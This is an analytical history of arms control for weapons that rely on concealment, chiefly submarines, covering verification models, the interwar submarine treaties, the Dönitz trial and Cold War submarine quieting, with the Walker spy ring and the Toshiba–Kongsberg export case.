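# What arms control achieved for weapons that depended on concealment

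## Weapons that lose their value when revealed, and why they are hard to limit

A concealment-dependent weapon is a military capability that loses much or all of its value once an adversary learns that it exists, where it is or how it works. Submarines, biological weapons, codebreaking and cyber tools all depend on concealment to some degree. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was highly successful at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. It kept this success secret because the Soviet navy could have responded by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring then gave the secret to Moscow. According to *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017), the Soviet navy took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to regain part of its tracking ability.

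The case also shows why agreements to limit such weapons are hard to reach. Washington could not have offered to limit its tracking without admitting to it, and the admission would have done much of the damage that the spies did. Governments have still tried to restrain such weapons since 1899, by treaty and by less formal means.

Nearly every weapon gains something from surprise, but a new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. Green and Long reserve the term "clandestine capability" for capabilities that may stop working altogether once exposed. Their example is the reported American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. If North Korea's engineers understood which flaws the technique exploited, they could repair them.

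A weapon cannot deter an adversary that has never heard of it. Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that in a long peacetime rivalry states sometimes reveal secret capabilities. They are more willing to do so when others could duplicate the capability anyway and when the adversary looks slow to respond. Washington probably reasoned this way in 1983, when it released intercepted Soviet air-defence communications to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The interception method was useful but hardly unique, and the Soviet Union would have found it expensive to change its procedures and encryption.

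### What an adversary can learn

A state can disclose that a weapon exists, how many there are, where they are or how they work. The harm from each disclosure depends on the weapon. A state can publish how many missile submarines it has without endangering them, because their safety depends on the enemy not knowing where they are. For a cyber tool, the sensitive fact is how it works. Its owner can admit to having such tools in general and lose little, but cannot name the software flaw that one of them exploits without putting that tool's usefulness at risk.

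A state can reveal that a weapon exists and still hide how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth technology was real but, according to a CIA officer who helped plan the deception, fed Soviet intelligence false details of how it worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. That is weak proof that the deception succeeded, since the engineering may have been too difficult anyway, but it shows that the aircraft kept their value after their existence became known. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145* that a navy can similarly convince others that its missiles can hit ships at a given distance while keeping the technical data secret.

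An agreement may require only one of the four facts, such as the number of missile submarines if it sets a ceiling on them. A ban on a whole class of weapon requires evidence that none exists, which is harder to supply than a count because inspectors have to look wherever one might be.

### Arms control and the ways of checking it

The usual definition of arms control, given by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin in 1961, is military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, and lower the cost of preparing for it. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a 2026 book on the design of arms control agreements, uses this definition and counts about 225 agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The count excludes unwritten agreements but includes terms that victors imposed on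 the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. A state can do some of this from outside with its own satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. It can also recruit spies and use newspaper reports. An agreement is closed if each side relies only on its own intelligence, and open if the side being monitored cooperates, for instance by admitting inspectors or handing over data.

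Some forms of restraint involve little or no verification. In confidence-building, states exchange information or contacts to lower suspicion without proving compliance. In a reciprocal pledge, one state announces a limit on its own conduct and the other matches it. A norm is looser still, a shared expectation about how states should behave that may or may not have legal backing. When inspectors do visit, the host may negotiate managed access, which lets it cover or withhold sensitive items while still allowing the inspectors to check compliance.

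### A model of the bargain

Most governments arm without agreed limits, although a bargain could in principle give each side the same political result for less money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can open its territory to inspection. They built a formal model to find out why states so often refuse inspection.

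In the model, two states, A and B, divide disputed benefits worth 1 in every period. A watches B, which might arm, and can respond with something costly, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, all of which count as conflict. A makes an offer at the start of each period. B chooses whether to open up to monitoring, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to invest in arms. The investment costs B an amount k and succeeds with probability λ (lambda). A detects an investment with probability τ (tau), which is higher if B opens up. If the investment succeeds, both states know at once.

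Without an agreement, B arms, and A either tolerates it or starts a conflict. Under an agreement, A gives B better terms for as long as B appears to comply, and withdraws them permanently if it catches B cheating. The surplus, S, is the value both sides save by avoiding arms spending and conflict. A can add at most S to what B would get without a deal, because A would do better without a deal if it gave more.

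B now compares honesty with cheating. An honest B keeps S. If B cheats and succeeds, it forfeits S and collects the gain from being newly armed, G, measured against what it would get if A caught and punished it. If B fails and A notices, it loses S and has nothing to show for it. If B fails and A notices nothing, B keeps S and can try again. Cheating therefore costs B the reward with probability λ + τ(1−λ), and a closed agreement can hold if and only if

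δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here δ (delta), a number below 1, is the weight a state gives the next period relative to the present one. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what B can expect to gain, minus the cost of the attempt.

Some invented numbers illustrate the condition. Let δ be 0.9, so that benefits of 1 in every period are worth 10 in all. Let λ be 0.2 and k be 0.1. Suppose conflict would leave A with 6.5 and B with 2, so that S, the amount it destroys, is 1.5. If a newly armed B could expect 6, its gain is 4. The left side is then 0.27 + 1.08τ and the right side is 0.62, so the agreement requires a detection probability of about 0.32. If arming would bring B 8 instead, a gain of 6, the right side rises to 0.98 and the required probability to about 0.66. Faster arming also raises the required probability, to about 0.61 if λ is 0.3 and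 the gain is 4.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum level of detection the transparency requirement. If A's own intelligence meets it, the two states can make a closed agreement. If it falls short, B has to open up, but B will refuse any inspection so revealing that A would rather exploit it than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this limit the security requirement. Inspectors who come to count missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack the base or notice that the army is short of ammunition, which raises the value of conflict to A.

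The same numbers limit how much inspectors can learn. B can shut them out and arm openly at any time, which is worth about 2.7 to B when its gain from arming is 4. That leaves A 7.3 of the total of 10. A's value from conflict is 6.5 before inspection, so an agreement can survive only if inspection raises that value to no more than 7.3. When B's gain is 6, the limit drops to 6.9, so the more dangerous weapon leaves less room for leaks even though it needs closer inspection.

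The tension between the two requirements is the transparency–security trade-off. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach an agreement, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. The severity of the trade-off depends largely on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive core of nuclear weapons, with a ban on making that material into bombs. Fissile material is produced slowly in a few large plants. Bomb-making is quick and small in scale, and it could be hidden at many military bases as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit all of them.

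The model assumes that B reveals its success immediately, because new strength is useful in bargaining. This fits concealment-dependent weapons badly, since the owner of a clandestine capability often wants to keep it hidden. If success stays hidden, and the hidden weapon is worth as much to B as a known one, B keeps both the weapon and A's reward, and λ drops out of the bracket on the left. In the worked example, the required detection then rises from 0.32 to 0.57 for a gain of 4, and from 0.66 to 0.91 for a gain of 6. The adjustment is crude, since a hidden weapon wins no concessions in peacetime, but the model probably understates how closely A would have to watch such a weapon.

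### The evidence from the interwar years

Coe and Vaynman's clearest historical test is the period between the world wars. The Washington and London naval treaties limited large warships without inspection clauses, which were unnecessary because a battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. In 1932 the British Admiralty judged inspection "clearly unnecessary" for checking the number of ships or the size of their guns.

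Only inspectors on the ground could have checked limits on land and air forces, because conscription could turn civilians into soldiers and factories that made commercial aircraft could switch to bombers. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because, according to Cabinet papers, its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. If France had seen what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", it would have had grounds to doubt Britain's guarantee against a German attack. No agreement on land or air forces followed.

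This is good evidence, because officials gave the reason in private, where they had less cause to invent one. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors after 1991 and in many American–Soviet negotiations. They note that the three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, though that figure measures the size of the rivalries, not how much of the arming an agreement would have prevented if inspection had been harmless.

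### Two properties of the technology

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe trace the severity of this trade-off to two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical form, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert a civilian version to military use. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they see more that does not concern them when integration is high. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, borrows their contrast between missile silos, which are large and fixed, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents.

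Vaynman and Volpe applied the two measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Because some technologies changed character over time, this produced 29 episodes, which fall into four patterns.

| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian use** | 2 episodes: long-range missiles from 1970, early space technology. Few obstacles, and agreements followed. | 16 episodes, among them warships, aircraft and artillery. Many agreements, which relied on national intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
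| **Hard to tell from civilian use** | 6 episodes, among them nuclear and chemical technology. Some agreements, with a narrow scope or intrusive inspection. | 5 episodes: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970. Almost no agreements. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination at the bottom right a dead zone, and they expect artificial intelligence to fall into it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement they find there, and they regard its weak verification as support for their view. Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which the superpowers attempted three times between 1978 and 1989, ran into the same difficulty. In a 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that ordinary spacecraft could double as weapons and that inspection close enough to tell the difference might disclose too much.

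The two accounts explain one important success differently. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and asked for inspections, which Moscow rejected. Eight years later the two governments limited the same missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the missiles had also moved into underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open launch pads, so by 1971 American intelligence could tell the two apart. Both changes probably mattered, since satellites had to find the silos before anyone could use them to distinguish missiles from space rockets.

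The framework has gaps for weapons that depend on concealment. It classes submarines as easy to distinguish, which is true in port, but they are hard to find at sea, and neither of the framework's two properties measures that. The data set also leaves out codebreaking, because it includes only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It records whether states reached agreements and how they checked them, but not whether anyone behaved differently afterward.

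### Politics and the wish for advantage

Other scholars emphasize politics over information. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, argues that treating arms control as a mainly technical way to stabilize deterrence neglects the quality of relations between the leading powers and their basic assumptions about world politics. The failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 gives this argument some support. Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept and, as Daley points out, neither came from seismology.

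A related objection is that states negotiate to gain an advantage. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) treats advantage as one of three historical purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability. He cites the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the wars. On this reading, an agreement fails when neither side can gain enough advantage from it, and inspection is secondary.

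Coe and Vaynman answer both points. They argue that domestic fights over arms control are bitter because the trade-off stops each side from accepting inspections thorough enough to satisfy the other side's hawks. They also argue that a government that believes in military superiority should still want it at the lowest possible cost, so that belief alone cannot explain why it would turn down a deal.

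The reply about hawks works where opponents sincerely fear cheating, but less well where no realistic inspection would satisfy them. Daley points out that opponents of a complete test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and insist that any remaining chance of evasion ruled the treaty out. The severity of the trade-off can also be partly a matter of political perception. Coe and Vaynman themselves report that Soviet leaders in the mid-1980s dropped their long opposition to inspection after concluding that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. The argument about cost assumes that both sides know roughly what a weapon is worth, but one side can hardly judge the value of a weapon that the other has never admitted to having.

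Vaynman's later book gives politics a larger role. She argues that upheaval inside a rival state makes its intentions harder to read, and that this uncertainty can lead to agreements. Governments that used to cooperate informally put their restraint in writing and add light reporting as a hedge. Hostile governments that had ruled out a deal may now risk one if it includes heavy monitoring. Politics helps explain when states try for an agreement, and the trade-off limits what they can agree on.

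### Judging whether restraint worked

A signed agreement shows only that governments found the text acceptable. Judging its effect requires knowing whether states changed their behaviour, whether they would have done so anyway, and whether the activity it covered mattered militarily.

The interwar naval treaties were fairly successful at reducing spending, since the great powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, until the competition resumed in the mid-1930s. Governments might have bought fewer battleships even without the treaties, but a general loss of interest in weapons cannot fully explain the decline, because they kept arming in other ways over the same years. The military effect is harder to assess, since a state that saves money on battleships can spend it on something the treaty does not cover.

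Sceptics press hardest on the objection that states might have shown the same restraint without an agreement. Vaynman describes, but does not set out to refute, a school of thought that sees arms control agreements as reflections of what powerful states already wanted. A state may give up a weapon because it has found a better one or because the weapon never worked well, and a treaty signed in the same year will then look more effective than it was. The best evidence against this objection is a record of officials who wanted to proceed but held back because of the agreement.

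Such records are scarce. Historians struggle to judge even the well-known Cold War negotiations, as Maurer notes, because they lack Soviet documents. Judging limits on weapons that depend on concealment is harder, because a secret programme and an abandoned one can look the same from outside for decades. A lack of reported violations is weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors, defectors or open archives had a fair chance of revealing one.

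## 1899–1945: rules that required submarines to give up surprise

Russia proposed a ban on submarines at the first Hague Peace Conference in 1899, but the delegates did not adopt it. For most of the next half-century, governments instead allowed concealed naval weapons and tried to restrict how navies used them.

The rules began with naval mines, which work best when the enemy does not know where they are. The mine convention of 1907, as printed by the US State Department, opens with an admission that a ban was impossible. It required moored mines to become harmless if they broke loose, and drifting mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their owner's control. A state that stopped monitoring a minefield had to announce the danger zone to shipping, but only "as soon as military exigencies permit", so in practice the navy that laid the mines decided when to disclose their location.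 The convention also forbade mining an enemy's coast with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping, so a navy could comply by naming a second purpose. The convention applied only if every country in the war had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the agreement, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war, although it influenced customary law, the rules that states come to treat as binding through practice.

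Governments applied to submarines an older law written for surface ships. A warship had to stop a merchant ship, search it and bring the crew to safety before sinking it. A surface cruiser could usually do this at little risk. In the First World War, German submarines increasingly torpedoed ships without warning, which helped bring the United States into the war.

### From abolition to rules

Britain depended on seaborne trade and had more to gain from abolishing the submarine than any other power. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, Lord Lee, who headed the Admiralty, offered to scrap all 80,000 tons of British submarines if the other powers did the same. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (1922), John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, recorded from the debate that Germany had kept an average of only nine or ten submarines at work near the British coast, and that Britain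 had needed at least 3,000 vessels to counter them.

The same figure explains why weaker navies wanted submarines. Albert Sarraut, speaking for France, called them a defensive weapon for countries with few battleships, and said that Germany's conduct in the war was a reason to condemn Germany, not the submarine. Italy and Japan also opposed abolition. According to Douglas's *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*, the United States had been willing to accept abolition in 1919 but now opposed it because it wanted submarines to defend its Pacific islands.

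The American chairman, Charles Evans Hughes, then proposed a ceiling of 60,000 tons of submarines each for Britain and the United States, and existing levels for the other three powers. France had about 31,000 tons and insisted on 90,000. The British delegate Arthur Balfour replied that a fleet of that size could only be meant for attacking merchant ships, and that Britain would accept no limit on the vessels it needed to hunt submarines. The conference therefore set no ceiling on the number of submarines, cruisers or destroyers.

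Elihu Root, another American delegate, offered rules of conduct instead. The resulting *Treaty relating to the Use of Submarines and Noxious Gases in Warfare* (1922) applied the old law to submarines and added that a submarine unable to follow it had to let the merchant ship go. The signatories recognized the "practical impossibility" of raiding commerce by submarine without breaking these rules, so they banned such raiding among themselves. Any country could try an offender as if for piracy, even one who had acted under orders. The treaty never entered into force because France never ratified it. Some senior American officers had expected little from it. Douglas quotes Admiral William Pratt, who wrote within days of the conference that the treaty "is made to be broken", and Admiral William Sims, who thought that any nation facing defeat would use its submarines to save itself.

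The powers tried again at London in 1930. The new text kept the duties toward merchant ships but dropped the piracy clause and the outright ban on commerce raiding. France and Italy did not ratify the wider naval treaty that contained it. In November 1936 all five powers signed a separate protocol that contained only the submarine rules and had no expiry date, and they invited other states to join. Germany had already told Britain that it would accept the rules whatever other powers did, according to the First Lord of the Admiralty (Hansard, 1935). Germany joined on 23 November 1936 (UK Government, *UK Depositary Status List*), and the Soviet Union followed in February 1937.

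### What a law-abiding submarine had to do

Under the 1936 Protocol, a submarine could not sink or disable a merchant ship until it had put the passengers, crew and ship's papers in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted as safe only if the weather and sea were calm enough and land or another ship was close by. The only exceptions were ships that persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search.

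A submarine captain who obeyed the rules had to surface, signal the ship to stop, examine its papers and wait while the crew got into the lifeboats. If the lifeboats would not be safe, he had to find another ship to pick up the people, take them aboard the submarine or abandon the attack. Germany's most common type of submarine carried about 45 men in a cramped hull, so it had no room for the crew of a freighter, let alone the passengers of a liner.

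Each step the rules required revealed the submarine's location and gave the enemy time to respond. A single shell from a merchant ship's gun could pierce a surfaced submarine's hull and leave it unable to dive, and a large steamer could ram it. The merchant ship could also radio for destroyers or aircraft, and a submarine that dived to escape them became slower than many of the ships it hunted. Lieutenant Hyman Rickover, who later led the American nuclear submarine programme, argued publicly in 1935 that the rules were impractical and that navies would abandon them in war despite the treaties.

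### How the rule collapsed

Germany entered the war with orders based on the rule. Its pre-war code for attacks on merchant ships required attackers to summon a ship to stop and to protect the people aboard, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the submarine U-30 broke those orders by torpedoing the liner *Athenia* without warning. Berlin denied responsibility, and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine force, had the boat's log altered.

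The German command then loosened its orders in stages. In late September it allowed submarines to sink ships that used their radios when told to stop, and in mid-October it allowed attacks without warning on any ship identified as hostile, except passenger liners. Late in 1939 Dönitz forbade his captains to rescue survivors. Weather and distance from land were to "play no part", as translated in Nuremberg Media's *Court Presented With Order Banning U Boats to Save Sunken Ship Crews* (2021). Under the Protocol, those conditions determined whether lifeboats counted as safe.

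Britain's conduct also made the rule harder to follow. The Admiralty armed merchant ships, told them to report submarines by radio and, from October 1939, ordered them to ram submarines if they could. Germany argued that such ships had become part of the British war effort and lost their protection. The British measures were a reasonable precaution after 1917, but they made a submarine easier to sink while it followed the procedure that the Protocol required. Each navy had prepared for the rule to fail, and its preparations gave the other a reason to stop relying on the rule.

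Admiral Thomas Hart, who commanded the Asiatic Fleet, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare about two hours after the first Japanese strike on Pearl Harbor, before anyone could know how Japanese merchant ships would behave. Less than three hours later, the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Harold Stark, sent an order that HistoryNet's review of *Execute Against Japan* quotes: "Execute against Japan Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare". Enemy provocation therefore cannot explain the American decision, which *Execute Against Japan*, by the American submarine officer Joel Holwitt, traces to planning before the war. Holland's review of the book notes that a panel of American submariners had concluded in 1919 that cutting Japan's sea routes was the quickest way to defeat it.

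Stark knew that the State Department would never consent, so he did not ask, and he privately told Hart what he intended. No known document shows that the president or his civilian advisers took part in the decision, according to Wisecup's (2010) review of *Execute Against Japan*. American submarines went on to sink 1,750 merchant ships, according to Japanese figures given by Charles Lockwood, the submarines' wartime commander, in *Unrestricted Warfare* (Papers Past).

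Governments usually learned of violations from survivors and radio calls, so better monitoring would not have saved the rule that submarines give up surprise. In the closed-agreement model, a state complies because it fears losing the benefits of peace, but states already at war had few of those benefits left to lose.

### The judgment on Dönitz

The Allied tribunal at Nuremberg tried Dönitz in 1946, and the prosecution had access to almost the whole archive of the German navy. According to the trial record kept by Harvard Law School, his lawyer pointed out that the 1930 treaty had dropped the criminal clause of 1922, and concluded that the naval powers had decided against using criminal law to enforce the rules on submarines. In written answers to the lawyer, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American Pacific Fleet, confirmed that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine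 warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

The Nuremberg tribunal did not hold Dönitz guilty for attacks on armed British merchant ships, because Britain had drawn them into its naval defences. But it found that he had broken the 1936 London Protocol by ordering submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in declared zones, and by forbidding rescue. The defence argued that a submarine's own safety came first and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said a captain who could not rescue the crew had to let the ship pass.

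The tribunal sentenced Dönitz to ten years in prison for waging aggressive war and for other war crimes. It said the sentence was not based on his breaches of submarine law, citing Nimitz's answers and a British order of May 1940 to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The tribunal thus upheld the rule but declined to punish him for a practice the victors had shared.

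### Ships that spies could count

The limits on capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) worked better for a time. Under the Washington naval treaty the United States agreed to give up 30 of them, including 15 unfinished ships on which it had already spent $332 million. Britain gave up 20 and Japan 18, according to Salmond. The parties checked compliance through spies, naval attachés and newspapers. A French delegate remarked that no country could easily lay a keel without the world knowing.

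Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty was confident it would hear if a submarine was being built. A limit on submarines could therefore probably have been checked in 1922, but it failed because France wanted more of them. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan each accepted a limit of 52,700 tons of submarines. Submarines were fairly easy to count in a shipyard and depended on concealment only once they went to sea.

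Spies were much better at counting ships than at measuring them. The Admiralty accepted that it would miss small breaches of the tonnage limits but expected to notice large ones. Germany later declared that the battleship *Bismarck*, laid down in 1936, displaced 35,000 tons. The true figure was nearly 42,000, but British intelligence largely believed the declaration. Japan left the wider system more openly. It gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits on its fleet lapsed two years later.

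Design work was harder still to detect. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany to build or acquire submarines. In 1922 German shipbuilders, with the navy's support, set up a design office in The Hague, beyond the reach of the Allied inspectors in Germany. The office designed submarines for Finland, Spain and Turkey, among others. A boat launched in Finland in 1933 was the prototype for Germany's small coastal submarines, and German crews took part in its trials. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have submarines again, and eleven days later the German navy commissioned U-1.

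The ban kept Germany from having submarines in service for about sixteen years. But it did not stop Germany from preserving the knowledge needed to build them, so the country could rearm far faster than its lack of a fleet suggested.

### Whether the submarine rules failed

There is a strong case that the rules failed. Germany and the United States, the two countries whose submarines did the most damage, both abandoned the rules when following them became a disadvantage, even though Germany had volunteered to follow them regardless of what others did.

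The best evidence that the rules changed anything comes from the American navy before the war. Many of its officers believed that if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, the enemy could hunt them down as pirates. The navy therefore taught submarine captains to be cautious and trained them to attack fast, armoured warships. As a result, according to Wisecup, it developed very few of its later tactics against merchant shipping before the war. The agreement did produce this restraint, although the fear of piracy charges had no basis in the 1930 text. The restraint ended on the first day of the war and left the United States less prepared for the campaign it chose to fight.

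The Protocol survived as law. Tonga and Fiji took on its obligations in the 1970s, and the Netherlands updated its entry in 2010. Holland reports that Holwitt found the Protocol is "still technically the law" and that a legal scholar said it exists "only in the thinnest stratosphere of reality".

The postwar trials suggest that the ban on killing survivors kept some force, since a submarine could obey it without giving up surprise. Two weeks after the Nuremberg judgment, a British court tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had passed Dönitz's later orders on survivors to departing captains. The law report *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946) treats an order not to rescue survivors as legal if rescue would endanger the submarine, and an order to kill them as clearly illegal. That reading restricts submarines much less than the one at Nuremberg, because it lets a captain sink a ship and leave. In 1945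 a British court had sentenced to death Heinz Eck, a submarine captain whose crew fired on the wreckage and rafts of a Greek steamer, and a firing squad executed him.

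## 1954–2026: submarine quieting, which no treaty limited

The submarines of both world wars travelled mostly on the surface and dived to attack or escape. The American submarine *Nautilus*, commissioned in 1954, had a nuclear reactor that needed no air, so it could stay submerged for a whole patrol. Aircraft with radar had given the Allies the advantage over German submarines in 1943, but they were little use against a submarine that stayed submerged. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of American anti-submarine warfare, reports that *Nautilus* made simulated attacks on 16 ships in an early exercise. Its weakness was noise. A diesel submarine could stop its engines and run on its battery, but the pumps that cooled the reactor on *Nautilus* ran all the time.

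From then on, a submarine's survival depended largely on how quiet it was. No treaty ever limited how quiet submarines could be, although governments tried several other ways to restrain the contest between submarines and the forces that hunted them.

### How sonar finds a submarine

A fast-turning propeller lowers the water pressure around its blades until bubbles form, a process called cavitation. The bubbles collapse with a hiss that covers a broad range of frequencies, and water rushing over the hull adds similar noise. Pumps, gears and generators vibrate at fixed frequencies, which the hull passes into the sea as steady tones. The propeller also makes a low tone whose frequency depends on how fast it turns.

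Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, but the pulse reveals the ship that sent it. Passive sonar only listens, and it works best at low frequencies because low sounds travel farthest. In the 1940s the American scientists Maurice Ewing and J. Lamar Worzel showed that a deep layer of the ocean traps sound so well that a four-pound charge of TNT would probably be audible 10,000 miles away. Around 1950 Frederick Hunt, who had run Harvard's wartime sonar laboratory, argued that the navy could use this layer to hear submarines hundreds of miles away, according to Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *The Cold War*.

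The navy built the Sound Surveillance System, or SOSUS, to do this. Each of the original arrays had 40 underwater microphones spread along 1,000 feet of seabed cable. Analysts on shore split the incoming sound into narrow frequency bands. The ocean's background noise in each band averages out over time to a steady level, and a submarine producing a steady tone in that band raises the average. Looking for these increases band by band extended the system's reach from roughly 100 miles to entire ocean basins in good conditions. On 6 July 1962 the station on Barbados made the network's first detection of a Soviet nuclear submarine, as the submarine passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, according to the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association's *SOSUS IUSS Log*.

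The navy took care to hide what SOSUS could do. Crews sent to follow up a detection used only passive sensors so that the Soviet captain would not know he had been found, and they often trained on fishing trawlers instead. The network also affected diplomacy. When Moscow proposed in 1969 to ban everything "of a military nature" from the seabed, Washington refused because it would have had to unplug its listening devices, according to Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea*.

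### What a cut of 20 decibels does

The decibel (dB) is a way of writing the ratio between two sound intensities:

difference in dB = 10 log₁₀(I₁ / I₂)

A reduction of 10 dB means one-tenth of the intensity, and a reduction of 20 dB means one-hundredth.

Sound also weakens as it spreads. If it spreads equally in all directions, its energy covers a sphere, and a sphere ten times as wide has a hundred times the surface. The loss at a distance of r metres, compared with the level one metre from the source, is therefore

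loss in dB = 20 log₁₀ r

Suppose a sonar can detect a submarine until its sound has lost 80 dB, which gives a detection range of 10,000 metres. If engineers make the submarine 20 dB quieter, the sonar can detect it only until the sound has lost 60 dB, and the range falls to 1,000 metres. A searching ship then sweeps one-tenth of the area per hour, and a navy that relies on fixed sensors needs a hundred times as many to cover the same sea.

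The deep layer that SOSUS used confines sound from above and below, so far from the source the sound spreads outward in a flat disc and the loss is closer to 10 log₁₀ r. This let the system detect submarines at long range, but it also made the system vulnerable to quieting, because under that formula a 20 dB cut in a submarine's noise reduces the detection range to one-hundredth. The formula simplifies real conditions, in which seawater absorbs some of the sound and its temperature bends the path of the rest. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) therefore investigates how warming oceans will affect submarine detection.

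### How engineers made submarines quiet

The American *Thresher* class of the early 1960s carried its machinery on a flexible raft inside the hull, so less vibration reached the water. The raft required a bigger submarine, which was a few knots slower with the same reactor, and flexible pipes had to bring in seawater at great pressure. Propellers with swept-back blades produced weaker tones but required very precise machining. A captain could also quiet any submarine by slowing down, which reduced cavitation and flow noise.

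The principles of quieting were not secret. Robert Morse, the navy's research chief, told Congress in 1965 that there was "no real magic in the technology". Applying the principles was the difficult part. When the submarine *Gurnard* turned out surprisingly noisy, engineers found many small imperfections in parts from suppliers but no flaw in the design. The United States had an advantage because it could test its own submarines against SOSUS, which sometimes picked up the wear in a single piece of machinery.

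### The Walker ring

For two decades Soviet submarines were louder than American planners expected. The planners had predicted that the *Delta* class of missile submarines would be much quieter, but in 1976 it still was not.

*Russia's Victor III*, in The National Interest, recounts that John Walker, an American sailor in debt, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1967 and offered to sell secrets. His spy ring revealed that the United States was tracking Soviet missile submarines. In the second half of the 1970s, the Soviet navy began to concentrate on protecting those submarines in waters close to home. American analysts could not explain the change until they learned about Walker, whom the FBI arrested in 1985.

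It is hard to say how much the leak mattered. From 1973 the *Delta* submarines carried missiles with a range of 3,500 to 4,500 miles, which could reach the United States from Soviet home waters, so Moscow had good reason to keep them there even without the leak. The quieter *Victor III* attack submarine, first deployed in 1978, is better evidence of the leak's effect. Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, told the Senate in 1984 that the navy had misjudged how quiet the submarine was. The Soviets had enough time to design and build it in response to Walker's information, since he had first approached them eleven years before its deployment. But American planners had expected Soviet quieting since the early 1960s, long before Walker could have prompted it.

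### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

Western governments also tried to deny the Soviet Union the tools to make its submarines quieter. They coordinated their export bans through a committee called CoCom, which prohibited the sale of machine tools that could move along three or more independent axes. A cutter with more axes can shape more complicated surfaces, such as those of a quiet propeller.

In April 1981 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four nine-axis milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller 30 feet across. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. Toshiba Machine told its government that the machines had only two axes, and Kongsberg said its controls were for the simpler model. A deal for four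 five-axis machines followed in 1983.

After the sale became public in 1987, American critics blamed it for the new quietness of Soviet submarines. The sale cannot explain the quietness of the *Victor III*, which went to sea three years before the contract. The first two nine-axis machines were in place only by December 1983.

The case is stronger for the *Akula* class, which by the mid-1980s was about as quiet as many American submarines. Watkins testified in 1984 that American ships could still find a *Victor III* by its low-frequency sounds, such as those from its propeller. Cote infers that the Soviet navy had by then quieted the machinery inside the hull, and that better propellers made with the Toshiba machines completed the quieting of the *Akula*. But the first *Akula* entered service at the end of 1984, only a year after those two machines were installed, leaving little time to learn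 to use them. The sale may well have improved the propellers of later boats, but it cannot account for the quieter machinery. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba* reports that the company also claimed the Soviets already had similar French equipment, though the company had an obvious interest in saying so.

Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too widely to be of much use. Critics said the propellers had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, which is a cut of 13 dB if they meant intensity and 26 dB if they meant sound pressure. When sound spreads in all directions, the smaller cut shortens detection range by a factor of about 4.5 and the larger by a factor of 20. *The Kongsberg/Toshiba affair* (Wicken 1988) attributes much of the American outrage to resentment over the trade deficit and to a Pentagon office that was fighting to keep export controls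 strict and needed support in Congress.

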